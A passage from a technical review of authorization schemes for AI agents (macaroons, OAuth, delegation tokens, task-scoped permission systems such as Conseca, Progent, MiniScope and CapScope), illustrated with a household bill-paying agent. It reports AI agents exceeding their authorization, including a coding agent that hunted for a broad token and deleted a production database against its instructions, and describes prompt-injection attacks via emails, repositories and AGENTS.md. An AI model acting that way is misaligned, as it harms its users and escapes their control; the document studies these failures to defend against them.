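| | Macaroon | Chain of certificates | OAuth with token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder narrow it offline? | yes | yes | no |
| Who can check it? | the service that issued it | anyone with the issuer's public key | the authorization server and services that trust it |
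| Work in checking | one fast hash per caveat | one signature check per grant | one lookup or signature check, after a call to the server for each exchange |
| What it exposes | the bank's and holders' restrictions, but not who added them | each party's key and grant | little to the holder if the token is a random string, but the server sees every exchange |

Faster checking was once a good reason to choose macaroons over tokens with public-key signatures. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for a keyed hash, 27 to check a public-key signature, 458 to create one and 54,000 to generate a new pair of keys. The household's token needs four hashes, which would take about 11 microseconds. But signatures are now fast enough for this purpose. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents a signed token that grows by 340 to 380 bytes with each grant, and checking a chain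 of five takes less than a millisecond. In a trial with several AI agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the whole scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. Either method therefore adds little to the time spent waiting for a language model.

Who can check the token matters more when a chain crosses company boundaries. With certificates, the bill checker can confirm that its grant is genuine before starting work. To check a macaroon, it would need the key K, and anyone who has K can forge tokens.

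Caveats seem able to express limits on time and budget, although Prakash also objects that they are too simple to do so. Expiry times are among Birgisson and colleagues' standard examples, and a service may define any condition that it can evaluate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies a more serious limitation. A macaroon preserves the final set of restrictions but not the record of who delegated to whom, which a bank may want, perhaps to refuse any payment that has passed through a particular firm. Certificates provide this record, but they reduce privacy because everyone who checks the chain can see who is in it.

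Narrow OAuth tokens take effort to obtain, so services tend to issue broad ones. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a user who drags one picture into an online photo editor. Under strict OAuth rules, the editor would need a separate token for each picture. In practice, it might get access to all the user's photos for an hour or more. A macaroon could give it access to just that picture for a few seconds.

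The two approaches can be combined. Madden (2024), in a set of slides on macaroons, describes OAuth tokens built as macaroons, with the scope and expiry time as caveats that a holder can tighten. He also warns that macaroons have no formal standard, which is a drawback when three companies have to read the same token. The token-exchange standard allows a token to list earlier actors, so Prakash overstates the problem in saying that an exchanged OAuth token has no record of the chain. But the server writes that list, and the AI agents don't sign their own steps.

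### Identifying the AI agent and its principal

A narrow token doesn't necessarily tell the bank whose AI agent is using it. South and colleagues propose three linked credentials, based on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that lets people log in to one site with an account from another:

- A user ID token identifies the householder. Her login provider issues it, as it does for everyday logins.
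- An agent ID token identifies the AI agent, and may describe what it can and can't do.
- A delegation token, which the householder signs, refers to the other two and states the scope and expiry time of the grant.

The bank accepts a request only if all three are valid and match. The description in the agent ID token can prevent mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a text-only AI agent that logs in to a patient portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal operates as if the physician were viewing the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent never sees the video, and the physician trusts its incomplete recommendation. With an agent ID token, the portal could have required a human to review the video.

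The householder might have to authorize her AI agent separately at every service, and her login provider could track its activity across all of them. South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative. These are signed statements that let the holder reveal only the facts a service needs. However, the software that supports them is less mature.

When one AI agent instructs another in ordinary language, South and colleagues propose that the recipient restate the limits on its authority in a structured form. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it will have read-only access to two columns of a transactions table, and either the user or the first AI agent approves this. This should catch some misunderstandings, but it is weaker protection than a limit enforced by the bank, because the AI agent that gave a confusing instruction may also approve a wrong restatement.

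### What the protocols carry

Three protocols cover much of the chain in the household's example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI agents to tools, the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find and instruct one another, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets them spend money. According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and A2A standardize how the two ends of a connection identify themselves, but offer only coarse scopes.

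MCP offers OAuth 2.1, an updated version of OAuth, as an optional layer. According to Prakash, writing in March 2026, this layer can authenticate whoever calls a tool but does not record the grants that led to the call. If the payment agent reached the bank through MCP, the bank could verify the payment agent without learning about the bill checker or the householder. Prakash also cites a 2025 scan in which the security firm Knostic found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers authenticated callers. More servers may do so now, but OAuth protects only those whose operators turn it on.

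In A2A, each AI agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills and prices. Prakash notes that the identity on the card is self-declared, so a fraudster could publish a card for an impressively named bill checker. A2A also tracks each task's progress, but in February Tomašev and colleagues found no standard place in it for a chain of signatures or for proof that an agent had completed the work.

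AP2 comes closest to what the household needs. Its central record is a mandate, a signed statement authorizing an AI agent to spend money for a principal. A mandate can cap the household's loss, and it leaves evidence of what the principal authorized. But Tomašev and colleagues found that AP2 had no built-in way to hold money until someone verified the work, or to recover it afterwards. A $120 mandate would limit the payment to that amount but wouldn't establish that the household owed it.

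### Two proposals for longer chains

*Intelligent AI Delegation* would fill some of these gaps with "delegation capability tokens", built on macaroons or a similar signed token. Such a token might give read-only access to one project folder in a user's online drive. Tomašev and colleagues also propose meta-permissions, which limit the permissions an AI agent may grant to others. They reason that an AI agent may be good at a task but a poor judge of who else can do it. The household's AI agent might be allowed to share the electricity bill with a helper, but need an outside check before letting the helper pay.

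Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak" for very long chains. At a set point, an AI agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. An AI agent cannot pay compensation, so the company behind it would have to accept the liability. Asking the householder is more practical, provided it happens rarely. Tomašev and colleagues call their protocol extensions illustrative, and Prakash notes that the token proposal came without a working implementation, so it remains untested.

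Ibrahim and Li (2026) tested parts of their system in *Overlaying Governance*. The system keeps delegations in a central graph and looks them up for each request, so tokens don't have to carry all the rules. They distinguish six types of delegation: full, limited in scope, conditional, limited in depth, limited in time, and dependent on several people's approval. An AI agent gets access to a document only if an unbroken chain connects it to a person who may access the document and the agent is working in the right context, such as a particular project.

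Ibrahim and Li proved that, under stated assumptions, their system never grants an AI agent access without such a chain. They then measured its speed on 13 artificial datasets modeled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest, with about 786,000 recorded relations, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. The added rules made the average check take up to 2.2 times as long. These results show that a server can run the checks quickly enough, but the tests did not involve working AI agents.

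The proof is also weaker than the containment rule. It shows that every access traces back to a person who has that permission, but designers still have to define what counts as a narrower scope in their own field. The system assumes a central authority that every participant trusts. That is reasonable inside one company, but less so for a bank, a bill checker and a payment firm that have never dealt with one another.

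### Bans on passing authority on

If the householder prefers that her AI agent hire nobody, she could set the permitted depth of delegation to zero in Ibrahim and Li's scheme. Prakash's tokens have a similar limit. In his tests, his system rejected all 600 attacks, including attempts to exceed that limit.

Bucci and colleagues object that a holder can get around a ban on delegation by sharing its secret or relaying requests. Relaying slows the work down, and a shared secret usually gives the helper more than the one permission it needs. In their example, Bob may read and update a resource, and wants to run a program that only needs to read it. Because the ban stops him from granting read access alone, the program has to use his secret, which also lets it make updates.

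Bucci and colleagues expect AI agents to be worse than people at obeying restrictions on delegation, since AI agents have circumvented rules to finish their tasks and have little reason to fear punishment. They propose letting a principal state a preference against delegation, which most holders of the authority would respect. They also describe an experimental system that warned employees when a delegation broke company policy, but let them go ahead if they gave a reason.

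This is a convincing case against forbidding a holder to share authority it already has, but it is much weaker for acts the householder wants to decide herself, such as changing a payee's bank details. Narrowing the authority doesn't make that change safe, because a single altered account number can divert every future payment. She can leave the power out of the grant. If her AI agent must be able to prepare such changes, the bank can require her to approve each one on her phone, so relaying a request wouldn't avoid her approval.

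A user may sometimes care more about who exercises judgment than about the act itself. She might trust her own AI agent to spot a suspicious invoice, but not a cheaper model at an unknown company. No capability token can prevent her agent from quietly following that model's advice. Her contract with the company that runs the agent could forbid the agent to use outside help, and she could sue the company for a breach. The ban wouldn't stop every violation, but it would give the company a reason to prevent them.

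### Keeping secrets away from the AI agent

Anyone who learns the last signature of a macaroon can use the token, and an AI agent might be tricked into revealing that signature by a cleverly written message. The damage depends on where in the chain this happens. Someone who steals the payment agent's token can do little except pay up to $120 at a time towards the household's electricity. The token from step 1 would let the thief pay anything presented as a bill, including one of his own. The secrets near the top of the chain therefore need the most protection.

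Karp's enforcer, described earlier, keeps secrets in a conventional program that acts at the AI agent's request. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers two newer systems with the same aim. MiniScope passes on the agent's requests during a session without showing the agent any reusable credential. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. For example, the householder might approve a payment of $118 to the electricity company for a particular invoice. A custodian holding the bank credential would check that the operation matched her approval before making the payment. If an injected instruction later changed the payee, the custodian would refuse to pay.

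A custodian that serves many households is an attractive target for thieves, and it has to be online whenever an AI agent needs it. It also relays requests, so the bank may not know which AI agent made each request unless the custodian identifies it.

Certificates offer a compromise because they are useless without the matching secret key. A small conventional program can keep the key while the AI agent handles the certificate. Even if the agent posted the certificate in public, nobody else could use it to spend money. The agent might still ask the program to sign a payment it shouldn't make, so the program should check each request against the grant before signing.

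## Why fixed permission lists fail for open-ended tasks

A program can check an AI agent's requests against a grant, but the result is useful only if whoever wrote the grant foresaw that kind of request. Suppose the household's landlord changes banks and, three days before the rent is due, emails the new account number from his usual address. The agent may pay only listed payees, and the list has the old number. The householder still wants the rent paid on time, but the permissions she granted don't let the agent pay the new account.

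The case against fixed lists runs as follows:

1. Least privilege requires the principal to know, when she makes the grant, which permissions the task needs.
2. In an open-ended task, the AI agent chooses its path as it works.
3. Different paths to the same goal need different permissions.
4. A list fixed beforehand will therefore either include permissions that the task turns out not to need, or lack one that it does need and stop the work.

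Bucci and colleagues make much the same argument, observing that the least set of permissions changes as an AI agent's work proceeds.

### How far the argument holds

Granting exactly the permissions a task needs requires knowing what they are, but people grant too many even when they could find out. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. These workflows are scripts with written steps, so their owners could have read them and listed the permissions required. Much of the excess evidently comes from the trouble of writing narrow grants, and would exist without AI agents.

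Many of the tasks people give to AI agents are routine. In most months a household pays the same payees similar amounts from the same account, and a short permission list covers all of these payments. If the household makes five payments a month and one in a hundred involves a surprise, the list will fail about once every twenty months, and the agent could then stop and ask. The argument against fixed lists is therefore weak for bill paying and much stronger for a general assistant or a coding agent, which may meet something unexpected every hour.

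Different paths do need different permissions, but a principal doesn't have to permit all of them. Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on plans. If G is the set of permissions in the grant and A(π) is the set that a plan π requires, the AI agent can finish the task when

```
A(π) ⊆ G   for at least one adequate plan π
```

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records locally, or fetch a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both plans produce a good enough report, permission for the local plan is enough. But the assistant has to look for that plan, and they cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

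The agent can't pay the rent on time within its permissions, because every way of doing so uses the new account. The householder could have prevented this only by granting the permissions needed to handle each surprise she wanted to cover, and most of those permissions would go unused in any given month.

Parkinson and colleagues describe the same dilemma for a coding assistant. One common type of GitHub token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository (project folder) that its user can access. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, instructions planted in a public repository led an AI agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read that one repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires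 writing code. Issuing a new token for each task is a sensible precaution, but it only helps until a task changes unexpectedly.

### Four mechanisms and a new account number

The usual ways of recording permissions all have trouble when the landlord emails new bank details. If an access-control list lets the AI agent pay only listed payees, the bank refuses the payment to the new account and the rent is late. If the list also lets the agent edit the payees, the agent can pay the landlord, but it can also pay anyone else who sends a convincing email.

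A role creates the same problem for everyone who holds it. A property management firm could create a second role for bill payers who may update account details, but the AI agent would need that role before the email arrived and would keep it even in months when no payee changed banks.

Attribute rules are more flexible because they base the decision on facts about the party, the resource and the circumstances. The bank might accept a new account number if the notice comes from the payee's registered email address and the new account is in the payee's name. This rule would stop a clumsy forgery, but it would also block a genuine change if the landlord had hired a letting company to collect the rent, because the names wouldn't match. If the householder dropped the name test, a thief who had broken into the landlord's email account could pass the email test.

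OAuth scopes tend to fail by allowing too much. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, explains that OAuth typically grants a general operation, such as transferring money, when the task implies a specific one, such as sending $100 to Bob. A general payment scope would let the AI agent pay the landlord's new account, but it would also let the agent pay a thief's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between permission to call a service and authorization of a particular call for a particular task and user.

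A better list would make surprises less frequent. Under Zhou and Zhang's rule that information can inform a decision without granting authority, a trusted source may settle a choice within a grant. Suppose the householder authorizes payments to "the landlord" and names a trusted directory that supplies his current account number. If the number in the directory changes, the AI agent is still paying a permitted recipient, but the same number in an email would be a request to add a new recipient. Using the directory would make the household depend on whoever maintains it, since that party decides where the rent goes.

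### When the AI agent meets a refusal

An AI agent that lacks a permission may look for another way to do the task, so the argument's assumption that a missing permission stops the work may not hold. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested AI agents on 286 tasks based on 44 documented incidents of agents exceeding their authorization. The agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of cases under benign pressures and 17.6% under malicious injected instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that most of the unintended actions its model Claude took on real websites involved working around a restriction instead of stopping.

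A case from April 2026 shows how much damage this can do when a broad credential is within reach. PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file.

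Crane had created that token only to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation offered by Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports an outage of 30 hours. The AI agent's instructions had prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

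Railway later recovered the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had more access than the work required, but disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no narrower ones. Customers could have limited a token to one project or even one environment, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make this option obvious. A token limited to the staging environment should have protected the live data. But as he describes them, these limits restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the live database. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, which gives customers time to undo a mistake whatever token caused it.

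A narrow list would have prevented this loss, so the case is evidence against broad grants rather than against lists. It also shows that a routine task can become open-ended when one credential fails. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that permission checks on individual tools cannot establish that the goals an AI agent sets itself stay within the approved task. Railway's server checked the token correctly, but nothing checked whether deleting a volume was part of the task.

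### Who decides what the grant leaves out

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. In work from 1986 and 1990, Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore started from the observation that no contract can cover every event. They treated ownership of an asset as residual control, the right to decide any use the contract hasn't settled. Who holds this right can affect investment even before a surprise occurs. A supplier who has rebuilt her workshop around a customer's machine will have to bargain with the customer if something unforeseen happens. If she expects to lose much of the benefit in that bargaining, she will invest less in the workshop. The theory therefore implies that ownership should go to the party whose investment matters most.

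*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents that work inside online accounts. Users invest in such an agent by designing workflows, specifying their preferences and setting up ways to monitor it, and they are discouraged from doing so if the platform can shut the agent out at will. This argument concerns how control is divided between the user and the platform. It has little force between the householder and her AI agent, because software doesn't work harder in the hope of a larger share. But the theory's starting point still applies there, since every grant has gaps and a designer has to choose who fills them.

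There are three broad ways to set the limits, and each gives that decision to a different party or on different terms:

| Limit on authority | Model | What happens to the rent | Who fills a gap | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by list | license or capability | it waits until the householder adds the new account | householder | whether a listed action makes sense this time |
| by purpose | agency law | the AI agent pays if that reasonably serves her aims | AI agent, subject to review | what the purpose covers, and who judges |
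| by what she holds back | ownership | the AI agent pays from the money set aside, unless she has reserved the approval of new payees | AI agent | how to use everything she hasn't reserved |

A fixed permission list is easy to enforce, but an action it allows can still be a mistake. If a rent payment times out, the AI agent may not be able to tell whether it went through. The list also allows a second payment to the same landlord, which could leave the household with two months' rent paid and no money for electricity.

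Authority defined by a purpose adapts much better than a fixed list. Agency law gives a human assistant implied authority for steps the principal never mentioned, and a court can decide afterwards whether the assistant went too far. A bank can't wait for a court, so a person or a program has to judge whether a payment fits the purpose before it is made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that makes this kind of judgment for its coding agent. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

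An owner gives an AI agent the most freedom by withholding only certain rights and allowing everything else. This reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should be denied by default. It is tolerable for a separate account holding $2,000, because the owner knows the most she can lose. It would be reckless for her main mailbox, because she could not list every way a stranger might misuse it.

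### The authorization-execution gap

Even when a principal chooses a limit well, the agent's final action may not respect it. In *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the divergence between what a principal intends to authorize and what the AI agent does. They trace it to three sources, which they illustrate with the example of Alice, who asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston the next morning for under $250.

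Her instruction is incomplete because she hasn't said whether $250 includes taxes, or what the AI agent should do if there is no suitable morning flight. The agent can also be misled by what it reads. If a banner on the booking site recommends business class for $40 more, the agent may treat this as Alice's request. Finally, when several AI agents share the work, each may apply only some of her conditions. One selects morning flights, the next picks an economy ticket listed at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees without checking the budget. Alice pays $263 even though each step looks acceptable.

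Wu and colleagues conclude that one check at the start cannot be enough, because the banner and the fees don't appear until later. They want further checks when outside material enters a decision, when an action is about to take effect, when the AI agent saves something for later use, and when it hands work to another. Authority can also be valid when issued but no longer match the principal's intent when the AI agent acts, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* notes. For example, if the householder moves out in June, a permission to pay the old landlord may still work in July.

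Designers could restrict the workflow and have a person approve important steps. Wu and colleagues accept that both measures help, but reply that an AI agent can satisfy early restrictions and still go wrong later. Their $263 ticket illustrates this poorly, because the booking would have failed if Alice's card issuer had applied the $250 cap she set before the work began to the final charge. But a cap would not have stopped a business-class ticket at $249 or an afternoon flight, and the case for checking along the way is much stronger there.

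A program can't observe Alice's intention, so each of those checks has to compare the action with an interpretation of what she wanted. Wu and colleagues don't claim that an AI agent can infer her intention perfectly, and their position paper reports no tests of the checks. They ask only that the agent have enough evidence to proceed, pause or refer the decision to someone, and that it not silently settle doubts in favor of acting. In practice, referring the decision often means asking Alice.

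### Asking the user each time

If the householder rarely got questions from her AI agent, she would probably phone the landlord to check when it asked about his new account. People who get many requests behave differently. Users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission requests in the company's earlier figures, and 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands.

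An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding exercise and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but low stakes alone would not explain why they refused less often later in the session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace permission requests by default with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

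Many users stop answering permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Bucci and colleagues call this pattern authority creep. In their example, a cautious user begins with few permissions and considers each request, then clicks OK out of habit, and finally grants broad access to stop the interruptions, which she is happy with until her bank account is emptied.

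An illustrative calculation shows how quickly requests add up for someone supervising a small team of AI agents:

```
requests per day = AI agents × hours per day × requests per AI agent per hour
                 = 4 × 4 × 10
                 = 160
```

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually runs three or four sessions at once. Anthropic also reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, or four hours per working day. If we assume that each of four sessions makes ten requests an hour, the supervisor gets 160 requests a day, which fits the company's description of "dozens or hundreds" of daily security decisions. At 15 seconds each, those requests would take her 40 minutes a day, and there would be 40,000 of them over 250 working days. If 40 were dangerous and she did no better than the testers, she would approve about 35 of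 the dangerous ones.

Bucci and colleagues suggest asking only at planned points or when the risk is unusually high. Claude Code's users turned down 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions, which gives this idea some support. Some may only have wanted a better plan, but a plan at least gives the user something to judge. The householder could likewise agree once to the monthly payments and hear from the AI agent only when a payee's details change. The request should show the old and new account numbers and advise her to call the landlord on a number she already has.

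## Working out permissions from the task

Companies give employees permissions by role partly because nobody has time to change them for every task. An AI agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and work out a list of permissions before the agent starts. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that this makes AI agents easier to govern than employees in one respect. But a task can develop in unexpected ways, so the list may have to change while the agent works, and designers disagree about what should be able to change it.

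### From a sentence to a rule

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian of Google describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), produces a separate policy for each request. A language model drafts the policy and ordinary code enforces it. The drafting model receives the user's request, the documentation for the tools and some "trusted context", information a developer considers safe from tampering. It never reads the text of incoming emails, so instructions hidden there can't influence the policy, although the AI agent that does the work still reads those emails.

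For the household, the process might go like this:

1. The householder writes, "Pay this month's bills before they are due."
2. Conseca adds trusted context from the bank: the date, the payee list and the past year's payments.
3. The drafting model writes a rule for each operation the bank offers, with a reason that a person can check.
4. Before each request reaches the bank, ordinary code compares it with the rules.

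```
pay(payee, amount)
    allowed:    yes
    condition:  (payee = electricity company and amount <= 180)
                or (payee = landlord, listed account and amount <= 1450)
    reason:     The household pays these two every month. Each cap is
                slightly above the past year's highest payment.
```

change_payee(payee, account)
    allowed:    no
    reason:     Paying existing bills does not require new bank details.
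```

The code allows a $118 electricity payment. If the landlord emails a new account number and the AI agent tries to pay it, the code blocks the payment and returns the reason, and the agent can ask the householder. The caps are guesses because the drafting model couldn't read the bills, so the code would also block a genuine $200 bill after a cold month.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried a prototype of Conseca on 20 office tasks, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The AI agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a fixed policy that barred only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that barred every change. They also planted an email asking for messages about security flaws to be forwarded. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent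 to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, which is also when a malicious email would be most dangerous. With this protection, the agent still completed almost as many tasks as it did under the policy that barred only deletion, though the trial was small and the designers wrote the tasks themselves.

### Changing the policy during the work

Conseca's drafting model can't prepare for a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because it isn't allowed to read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change after the AI agent has read the email. Its policies are rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, such as the recipient of a message, and any call that matches no rule fails.

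A language model writes the first policy from the user's task, then proposes revisions as results come in. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each revision with the current policy. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect immediately, but any revision that adds permissions needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance.

After the household's AI agent reads the $118 electricity bill, for example, Progent could lower the cap from $180 to $118 without anyone's approval. Adding the landlord's new account would need approval because the new policy would allow more than the old one. The solver can check that difference, but not whether the landlord's email is genuine.

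Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes injected instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. Only 6% of the policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which is far less work than approving every call.

### Permissions that cover a plan

MiniScope, from Berkeley and IBM, doesn't use a language model to choose permissions. The AI agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a conventional program calculates which OAuth scopes the plan needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, take the link between calls and scopes from each service's public documentation. The program then solves this problem:

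```
minimize    Σ cost(v) · x(v)     over all scopes v
so that     Σ x(v) ≥ 1           for each call, over the scopes that permit it
```

Here x(v) is 1 if the program selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and a scope's weight is the number of operations it permits. Suppose a plan needs the bank balance and the payee list. One scope permits the first and three other operations, another permits the second and three others, and a third permits both and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call would give a total weight of 4 + 4 = 8, while the third scope alone has a weight of 5. Such overlaps are common. For example, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations have more than one authorization route.

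The user approves any new scopes once, for the session or permanently. MiniScope then checks each call and adds the real credential only if the call is within the approved scopes. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was.

Zhu and colleagues also gave five language models the same plans and documentation, and asked each for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. On tasks that spanned several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose permitted, on average, 1.12 times as many operations as MiniScope's. The ratio was 1.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.94 for Llama-3.1-70B and 2.19 for Qwen3-30B. Newer models would probably do better, but there is little reason to use a language model for this when an exact calculation adds only 1–6% to the running time.

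The same calculation showed that six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested more permissions than their listed functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only functions, which needed scopes covering 32 operations, but it requested scopes covering 50, including deleting email.

MiniScope gives deleting an email the same weight as reading one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set of scopes. If two sets each cover the plan and neither contains the other, least privilege alone can't decide between them. MiniScope is only as precise as the scopes it works with, so a bank's general payment scope would still allow a payment to a thief's account.

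### Separate permissions for each AI agent

When several AI agents share a task, a single policy for the whole task gives each agent more authority than it needs. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes one agent that runs a program's tests and another that edits its code. Text hidden in the test results tells the first agent to replace a security key. A shared policy would allow this because the task requires one of the agents to edit code.

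In CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, a language model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and proposes all the permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks this list and freezes it as the upper limit for the task. Each AI agent then receives part of the list, so the test runner can run tests but only the editor can change the code. Bouras and colleagues call these permissions typed capabilities because each one covers reading, writing or running commands within stated limits. The host program keeps the permissions in a table and looks them up before every tool call, rather than giving them to the agents as tokens.

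Bouras and colleagues ran 300 trials with the model qwen3.5-flash. They combined five small repairs to Python programs with five hiding places for a malicious instruction and four kinds of policy, and repeated each combination three times.

| Policy | Successful attacks | Completed repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
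| One policy per task, shared by all AI agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

Separate permissions prevented most of the attacks that a shared task policy let through, without reducing the number of repairs. They slowed the work, partly because AI agents often repeated a malicious request after a refusal. Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two happened because the drafting model had left out permission to edit the code. In two more, the test runner found the right fix but the work never passed to the editor. The other three ran out of time although the tests passed. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that loads automatically.

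The four systems differ in what they read and what they depend on:

| System | Input | Output | Where it checks | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | request, tool documentation, trusted context | rules with reasons | before each action | the drafting model and the developer's choice of context |
| Progent | request, then results as they arrive | rules that change during the task | before each tool call | the first policy and whoever approves additions |
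| MiniScope | the AI agent's plan, services' documentation | lowest-cost set of OAuth scopes | between the AI agent and the service | accurate documentation and the user's approval |
| CapScope | request and file names | a ceiling for the task and a narrower list for each AI agent | before each tool call | the drafting model's ceiling and the host program |

Their results aren't directly comparable because each team used its own tasks and measures. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. It recommends counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

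### How often the permissions match the task

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation compares the permissions granted with those each task needs. It uses 600 task descriptions for an invented company with six departments. Each description has a label listing the minimum set of permissions the task requires, from a list of fifteen. A language model generated the data, and independent expert labels closely matched the model's. Each permission has a risk weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the fifteen weights add up to 31.

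An AI agent gets a permission only if three layers allow it: a limit on its department's permissions, a classifier that predicts from the task description which permissions the agent needs, and a set of rules against risky combinations, such as permission to both read a database and make web requests.

Noyan compared three classifiers on 100 tasks that none of them had seen. One was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies. Another was Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples in its prompt. The third was RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan had trained on the other 500 tasks.

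| Classifier | Tasks given everything they needed | Tasks given nothing they didn't need | Average risk weight of needless permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 57% | 67% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 58% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 77% | 0.63 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 left fewer tasks blocked by missing permissions, while RoBERTa-large granted fewer unnecessary ones. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large as a security gate because an attacker can't exploit a permission the agent doesn't have. A household might disagree if its AI agent had to ask for help with one errand in five.

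The department ceilings removed 27.9% of the total risk weight compared with granting all fifteen permissions every time. Adding RoBERTa-large, at a somewhat stricter setting, raised this to 84.4%. This is good evidence for setting permissions by task rather than by role. But removing permissions that a task needs also raises the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. At the 84.4% setting, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed.

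The rules against combinations removed nothing further while the classifier was working. When the classifier was bypassed, they cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks would have used only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying these rules when an AI agent tries to use the second permission, but has not tested this.

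Before the experiments, Noyan decided that for real use, fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a needed permission and precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary, averaged over the fifteen types) should be at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. The closest used a fixed list of approved cases instead of RoBERTa-large for decisions about outside email. Precision rose to 0.940, but 18% of tasks still lacked a needed permission.

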